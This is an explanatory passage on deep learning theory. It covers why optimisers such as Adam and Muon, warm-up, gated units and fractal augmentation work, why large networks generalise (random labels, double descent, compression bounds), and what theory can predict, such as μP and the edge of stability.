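Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same learning rate, whereas Adam adjusts the step for each weight. If g is the weight's current slope, Adam updates two running averages and then the weight:

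m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²
weight ← weight − η m̂ / (√ŝ + ε)

The first average, m, tracks the slope, and the second, s, tracks its square. Both start at zero, so at step t Adam corrects them by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and s by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and ŝ. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

In the earlier four-weight network, the slopes for w₁ and v₁ were −8 and −4. For w₁, the first step gives m = −0.8 and s = 0.064, which the corrections turn into −8 and 64. The weight therefore moves by η × 8/√64 = η. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.55, and v₁ likewise goes from 1 to 1.05. Gradient descent had moved them by 0.4 and 0.2. The sizes of the slopes don't affect Adam's first step, which uses only their signs. Later steps are smaller for weights whose slopes keep changing sign, because positive and negative slopes cancel in m but their squares do not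 cancel in s.

Kingma and Ba gave a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, whose loss is shaped like a single bowl. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that the proof was wrong. It relied on the effective learning rate, η/√s, never increasing. But s is a running average, so it falls after a few small slopes, and the effective learning rate rises.

The counterexample has one weight, which must stay between −1 and 1. In one version, the slope is 3 at every third step and −1 at the other two. The slopes add up to 1 over three steps, so the weight should decrease, and gradient descent lowers it by the learning rate η every three steps. Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1 divides the large slope by a large number and the small slopes by smaller ones. Once its running average of squared slopes settles into a repeating pattern, its three steps are about −1.05η, 0.76η and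 0.97η, so the weight rises to 1, the worst possible point.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version in which s never falls, but most developers kept using the original, whose popularity had never depended on the proof. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues showed that unmodified Adam converges, at least to the neighbourhood of a solution, if β₂ is close enough to 1 for the problem. The counterexample depends on choosing the problem after the settings are fixed, whereas developers choose the settings to suit their problem.

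### Why Adam beats gradient descent on language models

Adam is much better than gradient descent for training transformers on text, although the two perform similarly on many image tasks. Convergence proofs don't explain this difference. In 2020 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues attributed it to noise. They found that the gradients of language models occasionally take extreme values, which can disrupt gradient descent but have a limited effect on Adam.

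Frederik Kunstner and colleagues tested this in 2023 by increasing the batch size until each batch contained the whole training set, which removes the sampling noise. Adam's advantage grew, so noise can't be the main cause in that setting. They also found that a method using only the sign of each slope, with momentum, performed nearly as well as Adam.

A year later Kunstner and colleagues proposed that the cause is the uneven frequency of words. Suppose one word makes up a tenth of a text and another a ten-thousandth. The average gradient for the weights specific to each word is roughly proportional to the word's frequency, so gradient descent changes the common word's weights about 1,000 times faster. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so it changes both words' weights at a similar rate. This matters because language has so many rare words that together they account for much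 of the loss. The researchers also produced the same gap on images, where it is normally absent, by making a few categories common and many others rare, which is good evidence for their explanation.

Other researchers attribute Adam's advantage to the transformer's architecture. Yushun Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that curvature differs greatly between the parts of a transformer, so a single learning rate can't suit them all. They found the layers of a convolutional network more alike. In 2025 Teodora Srećković and colleagues found that gradient descent with momentum could perform about as well as Adam on language models if the batches were small and the settings well tuned. Part of the question may therefore be why gradient descent does badly with large batches. Rare words and uneven curvature could both contribute to Adam's advantage, and how much each matters is unsettled.

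### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, began with more theory behind it. It treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) summarises the method as replacing the usual update ΔW with the nearest orthogonal matrix. If the update would change one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, Muon changes both by the same amount.

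A geometric reason for doing this is that Muon is steepest descent if we measure an update's size by the most it can change the layer's output for an input of a given length. Suppose we limit that size to 1, and the gradient has strengths 3 and 0.1. The ordinary gradient step, scaled to the limit, moves by 1 and 0.033, and lowers the loss by about 3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.033 = 3.003. Moving by 1 in both directions lowers it by 3.1, the most any allowed step can achieve.

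This derivation shows what Muon computes, but not why that measure of distance suits neural networks. Developers have since used Muon to train very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, and researchers have proposed more explanations, of which Huang lists seven. Three describe the update as the solution to a geometric problem, and a fourth describes it as a continuous flow. According to the fifth, Muon prevents common patterns from drowning out rare ones, much as Adam may do for rare words. According to the sixth, its steps meet less curvature. The seventh is about how well gradients from different batches agree, and it implies that exact orthogonalisation is not the only possible source of the benefit, which would weaken the original motivation.

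Huang adds an eighth explanation, that Muon acts like a residual connection. An orthogonal update passes every direction equally, so it should keep information available to later layers. In a test on two linear layers, Huang first trained the first layer towards a target with Muon or gradient descent, then froze it and trained the second with gradient descent. Muon left the first layer further from its target, with an error of 0.045 against 0.031, but the second layer then needed 13,321 steps instead of 13,436, a saving of less than 1%. When both layers trained together, using Muon for the first saved about 12%. The analogy is loose, because a residual connection gives later layers the unaltered input and Muon does not. It also relies on residual connections, and why they work is still disputed.

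### Warm-up, gated units and fractal images

Almost all large language models are trained with learning-rate warm-up, in which the rate starts small and rises. Kaiming He and colleagues used a short warm-up in 2015 to get their 110-layer network started. In 2019 Liyuan Liu and colleagues proposed that warm-up helps Adam because its average of squared gradients at first comes from very few examples, which makes the step sizes erratic. Jerry Ma and Denis Yarats disputed this the same year. They argued that the first steps are too large, and found that a basic warm-up worked as well as the correction Liu's group had designed. Xiong and colleagues, who showed how badly Post-Norm transformers do without warm-up, traced the problem to large gradients near the output at initialisation.

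A more general explanation uses the limit of 2/η on sharpness. Dayal Singh Kalra and Maissam Barkeshli argued in 2024 that small early steps give the network time to reach a flatter region, where it can tolerate the full learning rate. This is consistent with many observations, including that warm-up matters less for networks that start in good condition. Developers can't yet use it to work out exactly how long a warm-up should last.

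Gated activation units have no comparable explanation. The feed-forward layers of many recent language models use SwiGLU, which Verma writes as

(xW₁) ⊙ SiLU(xW₂)

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the two matrices give a unit the values 2 and 1, its output is 2 × 0.73 = 1.46. If the second value is −3, the output is only −0.28, so the second matrix acts as a gate on the first.

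Noam Shazeer compared several gated units in 2020, reducing the layer's width to keep the number of weights the same. After long training, the loss was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Multiplying the two values with no activation function gave 1.648, so most of the improvement seems to come from the multiplication and not from the shape of the gate. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". A plausible guess is that a gated unit can multiply two features directly, while ReLU units can only approximate a product, but this doesn't explain why products are so useful for language.

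Gating also interacts with other techniques. In Verma's experiments, two of six Llama-style models with DyT failed to learn, and the failures disappeared when Verma replaced SwiGLU with a different unit. Verma suspects that SwiGLU's multiplication produces large values, which push DyT's tanh into its flat region.

PixMix, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a stranger case. It is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training images so that a network sees more variety. PixMix repeatedly blends each training photograph with fractals and similar abstract pictures but keeps the photograph's label, so a dog overlaid with a coloured spiral is still labelled a dog. Networks trained this way made fewer errors on blurred or corrupted images and were better at recognising when an image belonged to no known category, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

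The designers reasoned that fractals have a structural complexity that random noise lacks. This guided their choice of pictures, but it is closer to a rule of thumb than an explanation. It leaves open which property of a fractal matters and how much improvement to expect, and blending in ordinary photographs also helped.

### Three degrees of explanation

How widely developers use a technique has depended little on how well it is explained. Gated units, for example, are at least as common in language models as Muon, which has eight explanations. Some techniques belong in more than one group, because several partial explanations can remain after another is refuted.

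| State of the explanation | Cases | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Batch normalisation as a cure for internal covariate shift | The benefit survived added shift |
| Refuted | Adam's original convergence proof | A counterexample with one weight |
| Several partial explanations | Residual connections | Gradient rank, short paths and the loss landscape each account for some results |
| Several partial explanations | Batch normalisation and its replacements | Weaker branches, control of weight length and limits on extreme values all have some support |
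| Several partial explanations | Adam on language models | The gap appears on images when many categories are rare |
| Several partial explanations | Muon | A clear derivation of the update, but no agreed reason for its success |
| Several partial explanations | Warm-up | Early steps at the full rate are too large, for reasons that vary with the network |
| No serious explanation | Gated units | Multiplication helps, for unknown reasons |
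| No serious explanation | Fractal augmentation | An appeal to structural complexity |

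## Why very large networks generalise

Residual connections, normalisation and better optimisers mostly help a network fit its training examples. They don't obviously explain why it then does well on new ones. By classical reasoning, large networks should fail on new data because they are flexible enough to fit anything.

### A bound that counts functions

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's test error and its training error. Suppose a model can compute N different functions and training uses n independently drawn examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of those functions satisfies

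test error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The term ln N appears because the more functions there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the sample by luck. The term ln(1/δ) accounts for the risk that the sample is unrepresentative. Both terms matter less as n grows.

With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most one percentage point. For a network with 1.65 million 32-bit weights, N is about 2 to the power of 53 million, and the bound on the gap is about 19, or 1,900%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

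More refined theories replace ln N with other measures of flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of functions can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. A vacuous bound does not imply that a network will generalise badly, because a complex class may still do well on a particular data distribution. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a simple class is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution.

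### Networks that fit random labels

Standard image networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and training networks with the usual hyperparameters. An Inception-type convolutional network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gets 10%. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but got 85.75% of the test images right.

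A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, networks could also fit images of pure noise. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

The network and the training procedure were the same for true and random labels, so no property of these alone can explain why only the run with true labels generalised. This rules out explanations based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. It also rules out the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small class of functions to which the classical bound applies, because training on random labels would then have ended with a high training error. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain the difference either.

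The remaining candidate was explicit regularisation, meaning the methods that developers add to restrain a network, such as weight decay and data augmentation. Turning both off lowered the Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. Removing all regularisation had a larger effect on ImageNet, where top-1 accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would get 0.1%. Regularisation helps, but most of the ability to generalise remains without it. The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the data, because training must find something in real labels that random labels lack.

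### Many solutions, one of them reached

If a network can fit any labels, it can fit the training set in many ways, and most of them may be useless on new data. A two-weight model shows how training can lead to a particular one. Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with input (2, 1) and answer 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (2, 1), (0, 5) and (10, −15).

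The gradient for this example is always a multiple of the input (2, 1), so gradient descent starting from (0, 0) can move only in that direction, and it stops at the weights (2, 1). These are the smallest weights that fit, with a sum of squares of 5, compared with 25 and 325 for the other two. They also give the smoothest function. If the second input rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises from 5 to 5.1 with these weights but drops to 3.5 with (10, −15).

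The preference for small weights comes from the starting point and the update rule, not from an added penalty on large weights, so researchers call it an implicit bias. If the weights had started at (0, 5), training would have left them there.

Zhang and colleagues derived the same result for linear models of any size, but also found that small weights alone don't predict good generalisation. One such model had a test error of 1.2% on MNIST and a weight norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved.

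Gradient descent may not be the main reason deep networks favour solutions that generalise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained normally. The method is too slow for large problems, but the results suggest that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise greatly outnumber those that don't. Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, also argue that networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions.

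### Double descent

Statisticians expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling as the model captures more of the pattern and then rising as it fits noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again as models grew further. They found this pattern, called double descent, in random forests and linear models as well as neural networks.

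Even a linear model with two training examples can produce it. Suppose the correct answer is always 1 and the first feature of every input is also 1, so the correct rule is to give that feature a weight of 1 and ignore the rest. The other features are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Measurement errors make the two training labels 1.3 and 0.9. The examples happen to be close on the second feature, with values of 0.1 and −0.1, but on every later feature their values are 1 and −1.

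With one weight, the best fit is w₁ = 1.1. With two weights, the model can fit both labels, which requires

w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1.3
w₁ − 0.1w₂ = 0.9

The solution is w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 2. The second weight is large because a small difference in the feature has to account for a sizeable difference in the labels. On a new input whose second feature is 1, the model predicts 3.1.

Adding a third feature makes this much easier. Many solutions now exist, and the one with the smallest weights has w₂ ≈ 0.02 and w₃ ≈ 0.2. Adding more features spreads the noise even more thinly.

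| Number of weights | Fits both training labels? | Average squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1.00 |
| 1 | no | 0.01 |
| 2 | yes | 4.01 |
| 3 | yes | 0.05 |
| 12 | yes | 0.014 |
| 102 | yes | 0.010 |

*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) relates the size of such errors to the smallest singular value of the matrix of training inputs. In this example, that singular value is 0.14 with two weights and 1.41 with three. The second descent also depends on training arriving at the solution with the smallest weights, because a model with 102 weights also has many solutions that predict very badly.

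The error in this example never falls below that of the one-weight model, which could already represent the whole rule. In practice, a larger model may also represent better functions than a smaller one can, so the second descent can go lower than the first. Linear examples leave out other things too. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) analyses a richer model and finds that explaining the peak in that model's error requires separating several sources of randomness.

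Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, argues that double descent doesn't contradict the classical trade-off taught in textbooks. The second descent appears only in predictions for new inputs, whereas the classical trade-off concerns fresh labels for the training inputs. In the example, every model with two or more weights predicts 1.3 and 0.9 for the two training inputs, so weights beyond the second don't change the predictions there.

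### Bounds based on compression

A small change to the classical bound makes it usable for large networks. Before seeing the data, we give every function h a share P(h), with the shares adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Giving each of the N functions an equal share, 1/N, yields the classical bound. With unequal shares, the penalty depends on the share given to the function that training produced, not on how many other functions the network could have computed.

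One way to set the shares is by file size. If a trained network compresses to C bits, its share is roughly 2 to the power of −C, and ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. If a network fits 50,000 training images perfectly and compresses to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, its test error is at most about 24%, with 95% confidence. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that has memorised them cannot normally be compressed below that size. At that size the bound exceeds 100%. Unlike a bound based on VC dimension, this one therefore differs between the two runs of the random-label experiment.

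The best bounds of this type are informative. Wilson reports that in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, proved with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million weights. Larger models compressed better relative to what they had learned and got better bounds, whereas counting weights would suggest worse ones.

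Those early bounds treated each document as one example, which kept n small. As a result, the models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead, which makes n far larger, and extends non-vacuous bounds to models with 70 billion weights.

A compression bound proves that a particular network will generalise, given that it fits the data and can be compressed well, but it does not explain why training produced a network that can be compressed.

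### Measures that fail to track generalisation

Even a vacuous bound might be useful if it ranked networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, using 40 measures and more than 10,000 convolutional networks. In their main experiment, they chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters, giving 2,187 combinations, and trained each network to about the same training loss. They scored each measure from −1 to 1, where 1 means it ranks the networks exactly by their generalisation gaps, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the ranking is backwards.

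Some measures can score well for the wrong reason. One that used only a network's depth would score 0.362, so Jiang and colleagues also computed a controlled score, which compares networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and averages the results.

| Measure | Overall score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
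| Path norm (combines the weights along every route through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sensitivity of the training error to changes in the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Depth alone | 0.362 | 0.11 |

The spectral bound came from a proof, yet networks it rated worse usually generalised better. The sensitivity measure, which is related to sharpness, did best. A follow-up by Dziugaite and colleagues, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), was more discouraging, because each of the 24 measures it examined always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

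Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed that such measures are fragile. When they trained a 50-layer residual network on small images of clothing, switching from gradient descent with momentum to Adam changed the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 on the smallest training sets, while the test error barely changed. They also report that the tightest compression bound fails their tests. A bound based on how often random weights fit the data did better and correctly ranked datasets by difficulty. But it ignores how training changes a network's internal features, so it can't be the whole explanation.

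### A limit on uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some bounds on generalisation error get worse with more training data. When they trained a five-layer network on more MNIST examples, its test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, where m is the number of examples. Two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values.

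Nagarajan and Kolter traced the trouble with generalisation bounds for large networks to uniform convergence, the method behind most of them. This method requires training and test error to be close for every function in a class at once, on all but a few unusual datasets. They proved that in some cases it cannot give a useful bound even when the class is restricted to the functions that training produces.

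The simplest case is a linear classifier. A few entries of each input carry the signal, and a very large number of others are noise. One pass of gradient descent learns the signal and also adds up the noise from all the training examples. A positive score means the classifier is right. On a training example, the signal contributes 4 to the score and the example's own noise contributes about 32, so the total is about 36. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to anything the classifier has stored and contributes almost nothing, so the score is about 4 and the classifier is still right.

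Reversing the noise in every training example changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets them all wrong. The reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original, so a uniform convergence bound cannot exclude it as unusual. Any such bound must therefore allow for an error of nearly 100%, although the true test error is close to zero.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different radius. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple overall function with tiny irregularities around the training examples. Compressing a network may remove the irregularities, which could be why compressed networks have good bounds. The proof doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, nor bounds that limit the gap in only one direction, if such bounds can be derived.

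### Whether deep learning is a special case

Wilson thinks the mystery is exaggerated, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His main example is a polynomial with a very high maximum power, fitted by minimising

error on the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 10, a coefficient of 1 costs 10 on x and 100,000 on x⁵. If the data lie near a straight line, the polynomial stays close to a line, but it can also bend enough to fit pure noise. It therefore does what the networks did in the random-label experiment. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference for some functions that does not forbid the others.

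He also uses a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, to reproduce the experiment's results for partly random labels, and he dates the first reports of double descent to 1989. The theory isn't new either, since bounds that assign unequal shares to functions go back decades.

These examples show that a model can fit all its training data and still generalise, and that this is neither paradoxical nor peculiar to neural networks. They explain less about where a network's preference for simple functions comes from. Wilson gave the polynomial its preference by choosing the penalty, but nobody designed the one in a deep network. He calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for simple functions. One suggestion is that flat regions of the loss landscape fill a larger share of the space as weights are added. Rounding the weights of a network in a flat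 region barely changes its loss, so the network compresses well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to how newer explanations use the word "simple". In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of functions, and a theorem connects it to a small generalisation gap. The guarantee holds for a small class even if every function in it is complicated. The newer explanations call individual functions simple, but whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. The functions sin(αx), for example, have only one adjustable number, yet their VC dimension is infinite.

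In the compression bound, the language used to describe functions determines each function's share of the total prior probability, P(h). We could choose a language that gives half the total to one bizarre function, which would then count as the simplest. The bound would still be true, but it would be useful only if that function happened to fit the data. Wilson accepts that a badly chosen P(h) makes the bound loose, but argues that both neural networks and real-world data favour functions that short programs can compute. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this a substantial assumption about the world, and say that calling it Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, doesn't justify it.

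Some evidence suggests that the right preference varies with the task. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but not tabular data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward attribute the success on images to the statistics of photographs, whose correlations follow power laws that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Explanations like theirs are narrower than a general preference for simplicity, but they specify what the network and the data have in common.

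## What theory can predict before training

Most of the explanations so far came after developers knew that a technique worked. On some narrower questions, researchers have calculated the answer before training a network and then checked it. These questions include the order in which simple networks learn the parts of a task, the best learning rate for a wider network, the curvature that training will reach, and the loss of a larger model. These results are the best evidence against the claim that theory is useless in deep learning.

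Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity. Some large-scale quantities, such as the loss, follow simple empirical laws. Researchers can isolate the effects of many hyperparameters. Very different networks also often behave alike. For example, diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their architectures differ. Such similarities are more a reason for optimism than a prediction, since behaviour that many systems share probably depends on few of their details.

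### The order in which a network learns

A deep linear network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently because its weights multiply each other. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved its training exactly, assuming that the inputs vary equally in every direction and that the starting weights line up with the task. The task then splits into separate components, each with a strength s. A two-layer network learns each component through a product of two weights, u = w₂w₁. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are very small, then

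du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is training time. Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and stops at u = s. A component that starts at u₀ is half learned at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

Suppose a task has components of strength 3 and 1, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.001. The network has learned half of the strong component at t = 1.33 and half of the weak one at t = 3.45. At t = 2 it has learned 98% of the strong component and 5% of the weak one. A single layer starting from zero would reach the halfway point of both at t = 0.69, so the ordering comes from depth. Smaller starting weights widen the gap. If both learned strengths start at 0.000001, the halfway times are 2.49 and 6.91.

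Experiments on linear networks match these curves. Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, but they match the curves only qualitatively. Theorists have solved several nonlinear models, each covering one aspect of learning under its own assumptions about the data.

One exact result carries over to ReLU networks. With very small steps, the sum of the squared weights going into a unit minus the sum of the squared weights coming out of it stays constant throughout training. In the four-weight network from the beginning, w₁² − v₁² started at 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 changed it to 0.81 − 1.44 = −0.63. A learning rate of 0.005 would have changed it only to −0.749, because this change shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

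### Test error when the features stay fixed

Theorists can also make a network linear in its weights while leaving it nonlinear in its input. Near the starting weights θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. Training this approximation depends on the data only through the neural tangent kernel, which compares the slopes at two inputs:

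K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

In the four-weight network, the slopes for w₁ and v₁ are 2 and 1 at x = 2, and 4 and 2 at x = 4. The other two slopes are zero. This gives K(2, 2) = 5 and K(2, 4) = 10, so a gradient step on the example at x = 2 moves the output at x = 4 twice as far as the output at x = 2. For the step with a learning rate of 0.05, the approximation predicts new outputs of 2 and 4. The actual outputs were 2.16 and 4.32.

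Under a common way of scaling the starting weights, the approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity, because each weight barely has to change. Theorists can then calculate the average test error for a given task from the kernel and the structure of the inputs, and their predictions match experiments closely. By contrast, many of the generalisation measures that Jiang and colleagues tested failed even to rank networks correctly.

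In the kernel theory, the kernel is fixed at the start of training, so the hidden units never adapt to the data. Ordinary networks do adapt, and they often need far less data than the theory predicts. Developers prefer networks that adapt, but the theory is most accurate for those that don't.

Whether the hidden units adapt during training depends on how the network scales its output. Suppose the output is a constant times the sum of n hidden units, and training must move every unit by the same amount to change the output by 1. If the constant is 1/√n, each unit must move by 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. This movement shrinks to zero as n goes to infinity, which theorists call the lazy regime. If the constant is 1/n, each unit must move by 1 for any n, which is called the rich, or feature-learning, regime.

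The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU units learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions used by the smaller network. Pretrained language models seem to be close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), so kernel theory may describe fine-tuning better than the original training.

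### The best learning rate for a wider network

Developers usually want the rich regime at every width, but they can't afford to tune the learning rate of a very large model by trial and error. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how the settings should change with width. They wrote the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

where experiments on a small model supply η₀ and the theory supplies the exponent c. They found that every choice of exponents that neither blows up nor stalls leads to one of two limits, in which the features either stay frozen or evolve. The scaling that keeps them evolving is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

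The exponent follows from how many weight changes add up. A hidden unit sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. With random starting weights, the terms partly cancel, so the sum grows as √n, and giving the weights a spread of 1/√n keeps its size steady. The changes made by training don't cancel this way, because each weight moves in the direction set by its own gradient. Adam's first step moves every weight by the learning rate η, so if the inputs are about 1 in size, the unit's value changes by about nη.

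Suppose a developer finds that 0.001 is the best learning rate at a width of 256. The first step then changes a hidden unit by about 0.256. At a width of 4,096, the same learning rate would change it by about 4.1, which is probably too much. Keeping the change at 0.256 requires a learning rate 16 times smaller, 0.0000625. The learning rate for these layers therefore scales as the width to the power c, with c equal to −1. For the weights applied to the network's input, c is 0 because the length of the input doesn't grow with the width.

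Yang and colleagues tested μP in 2022 on transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the standard settings, but stayed nearly constant under μP. A developer could therefore tune the learning rate on a narrow model, which takes less compute, and reuse it on a wider one. Few theories in deep learning have provided a design rule that works this well.

The theory predicts how the best learning rate changes, but not its value. Its proof also applies to infinite width, whereas real models have widths far smaller than the number of examples they train on. The method is useful only because the best settings stop changing at quite modest widths, which the proof does not guarantee. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the weight matrices settle quickly and largely determine the best settings. Researchers still disagree about the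 exponent for depth.

Similar arithmetic applies to batch size. Two steps with learning rate η, on equal-sized batches with gradients g₁ and g₂, change the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂) in total. A single step on the combined batch, whose average gradient is (g₁ + g₂)/2, makes the same change if the learning rate is 2η. Doubling the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps should therefore leave training almost unchanged, as long as the gradient doesn't change much between the two steps.

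With Adam, the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size. When noise dominates the gradients, making the batch four times as large halves their typical size. Adam divides by that size, so its steps already double, and doubling the learning rate makes them four times as large, matching the increase in batch size.

### Curvature at the edge of stability

Researchers can also use the learning rate, η, to predict how sharply the loss will curve. If the loss for a single weight x is ½Sx², where S is the sharpness, the slope is Sx, so a gradient step turns x into (1 − ηS)x. The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so the sharpness must be below 2/η, the limit from the debate over batch normalisation. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. If S is 15, each step halves the distance to the minimum and crosses to the other side. If S is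 21, each step multiplies the distance by 1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as far away.

By this reasoning, a network should either keep its sharpness below 2/η or diverge. Neither happened in the 2021 experiments of Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, which used the whole training set for every step. The sharpness settled at about 2/η, and the loss often rose for short periods but kept falling over the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability. A developer who knows only the learning rate can therefore predict where the sharpness will level off, if training lasts long enough to reach that point.

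*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows a small vision transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the sharpness threshold is 200. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, and the loss rose. Before training could diverge, the sharpness dropped below the threshold and the swings died down.

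Alex Damian and colleagues had explained the drop in 2022. A loss with a second weight z that controls the curvature is enough to show it:

L(x, z) = ½zx²

The slope with respect to z is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the minimum. Each gradient step therefore lowers z by ½ηx², and larger swings lower it faster. With η = 0.1, x = 1 and z = 21, the swings first grow to about 1.8. After ten steps z has fallen below 20, and the swings start to shrink. In a real network, the rest of the loss pushes the sharpness up again, and the cycle repeats.

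The individual swings are hard to predict, so Cohen and colleagues calculated their average effect. Their central flow is a smooth path through the weights w:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. It is zero while the sharpness is below the threshold. At the threshold, if further training would raise the sharpness, σ² takes the only value that holds it steady:

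σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

For example, if ∇L = (−4, 1) and ∇S = (2, 0), then σ² = 4 and the expression in square brackets is (0, 1). The flow has removed the part of the gradient step that would have raised the sharpness and kept the rest. (With several directions at the threshold, a matrix replaces σ².)

None of the constants in these equations are fitted to a training run. Cohen and colleagues ran the flow and real gradient descent from the same starting weights in six kinds of network, including a residual network, an LSTM and a transformer. The two paths generally stayed close, and the flow predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings. Without the sharpness term, the equation's path drifted away from the real one.

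The group also derived a flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They found from it that RMSProp moves towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps, though nobody had designed it to. When they removed this effect from the equations, the loss fell more slowly.

The match gets worse with large learning rates, with ReLU, and often with the standard classification loss. The theory also doesn't cover the mini-batches that developers usually use, and calculating the flow takes so much computation that the tests used small networks. The original derivation was heuristic, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same flow as a formal limit, assuming that the loss forms a sharp valley. There is still no explanation for why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

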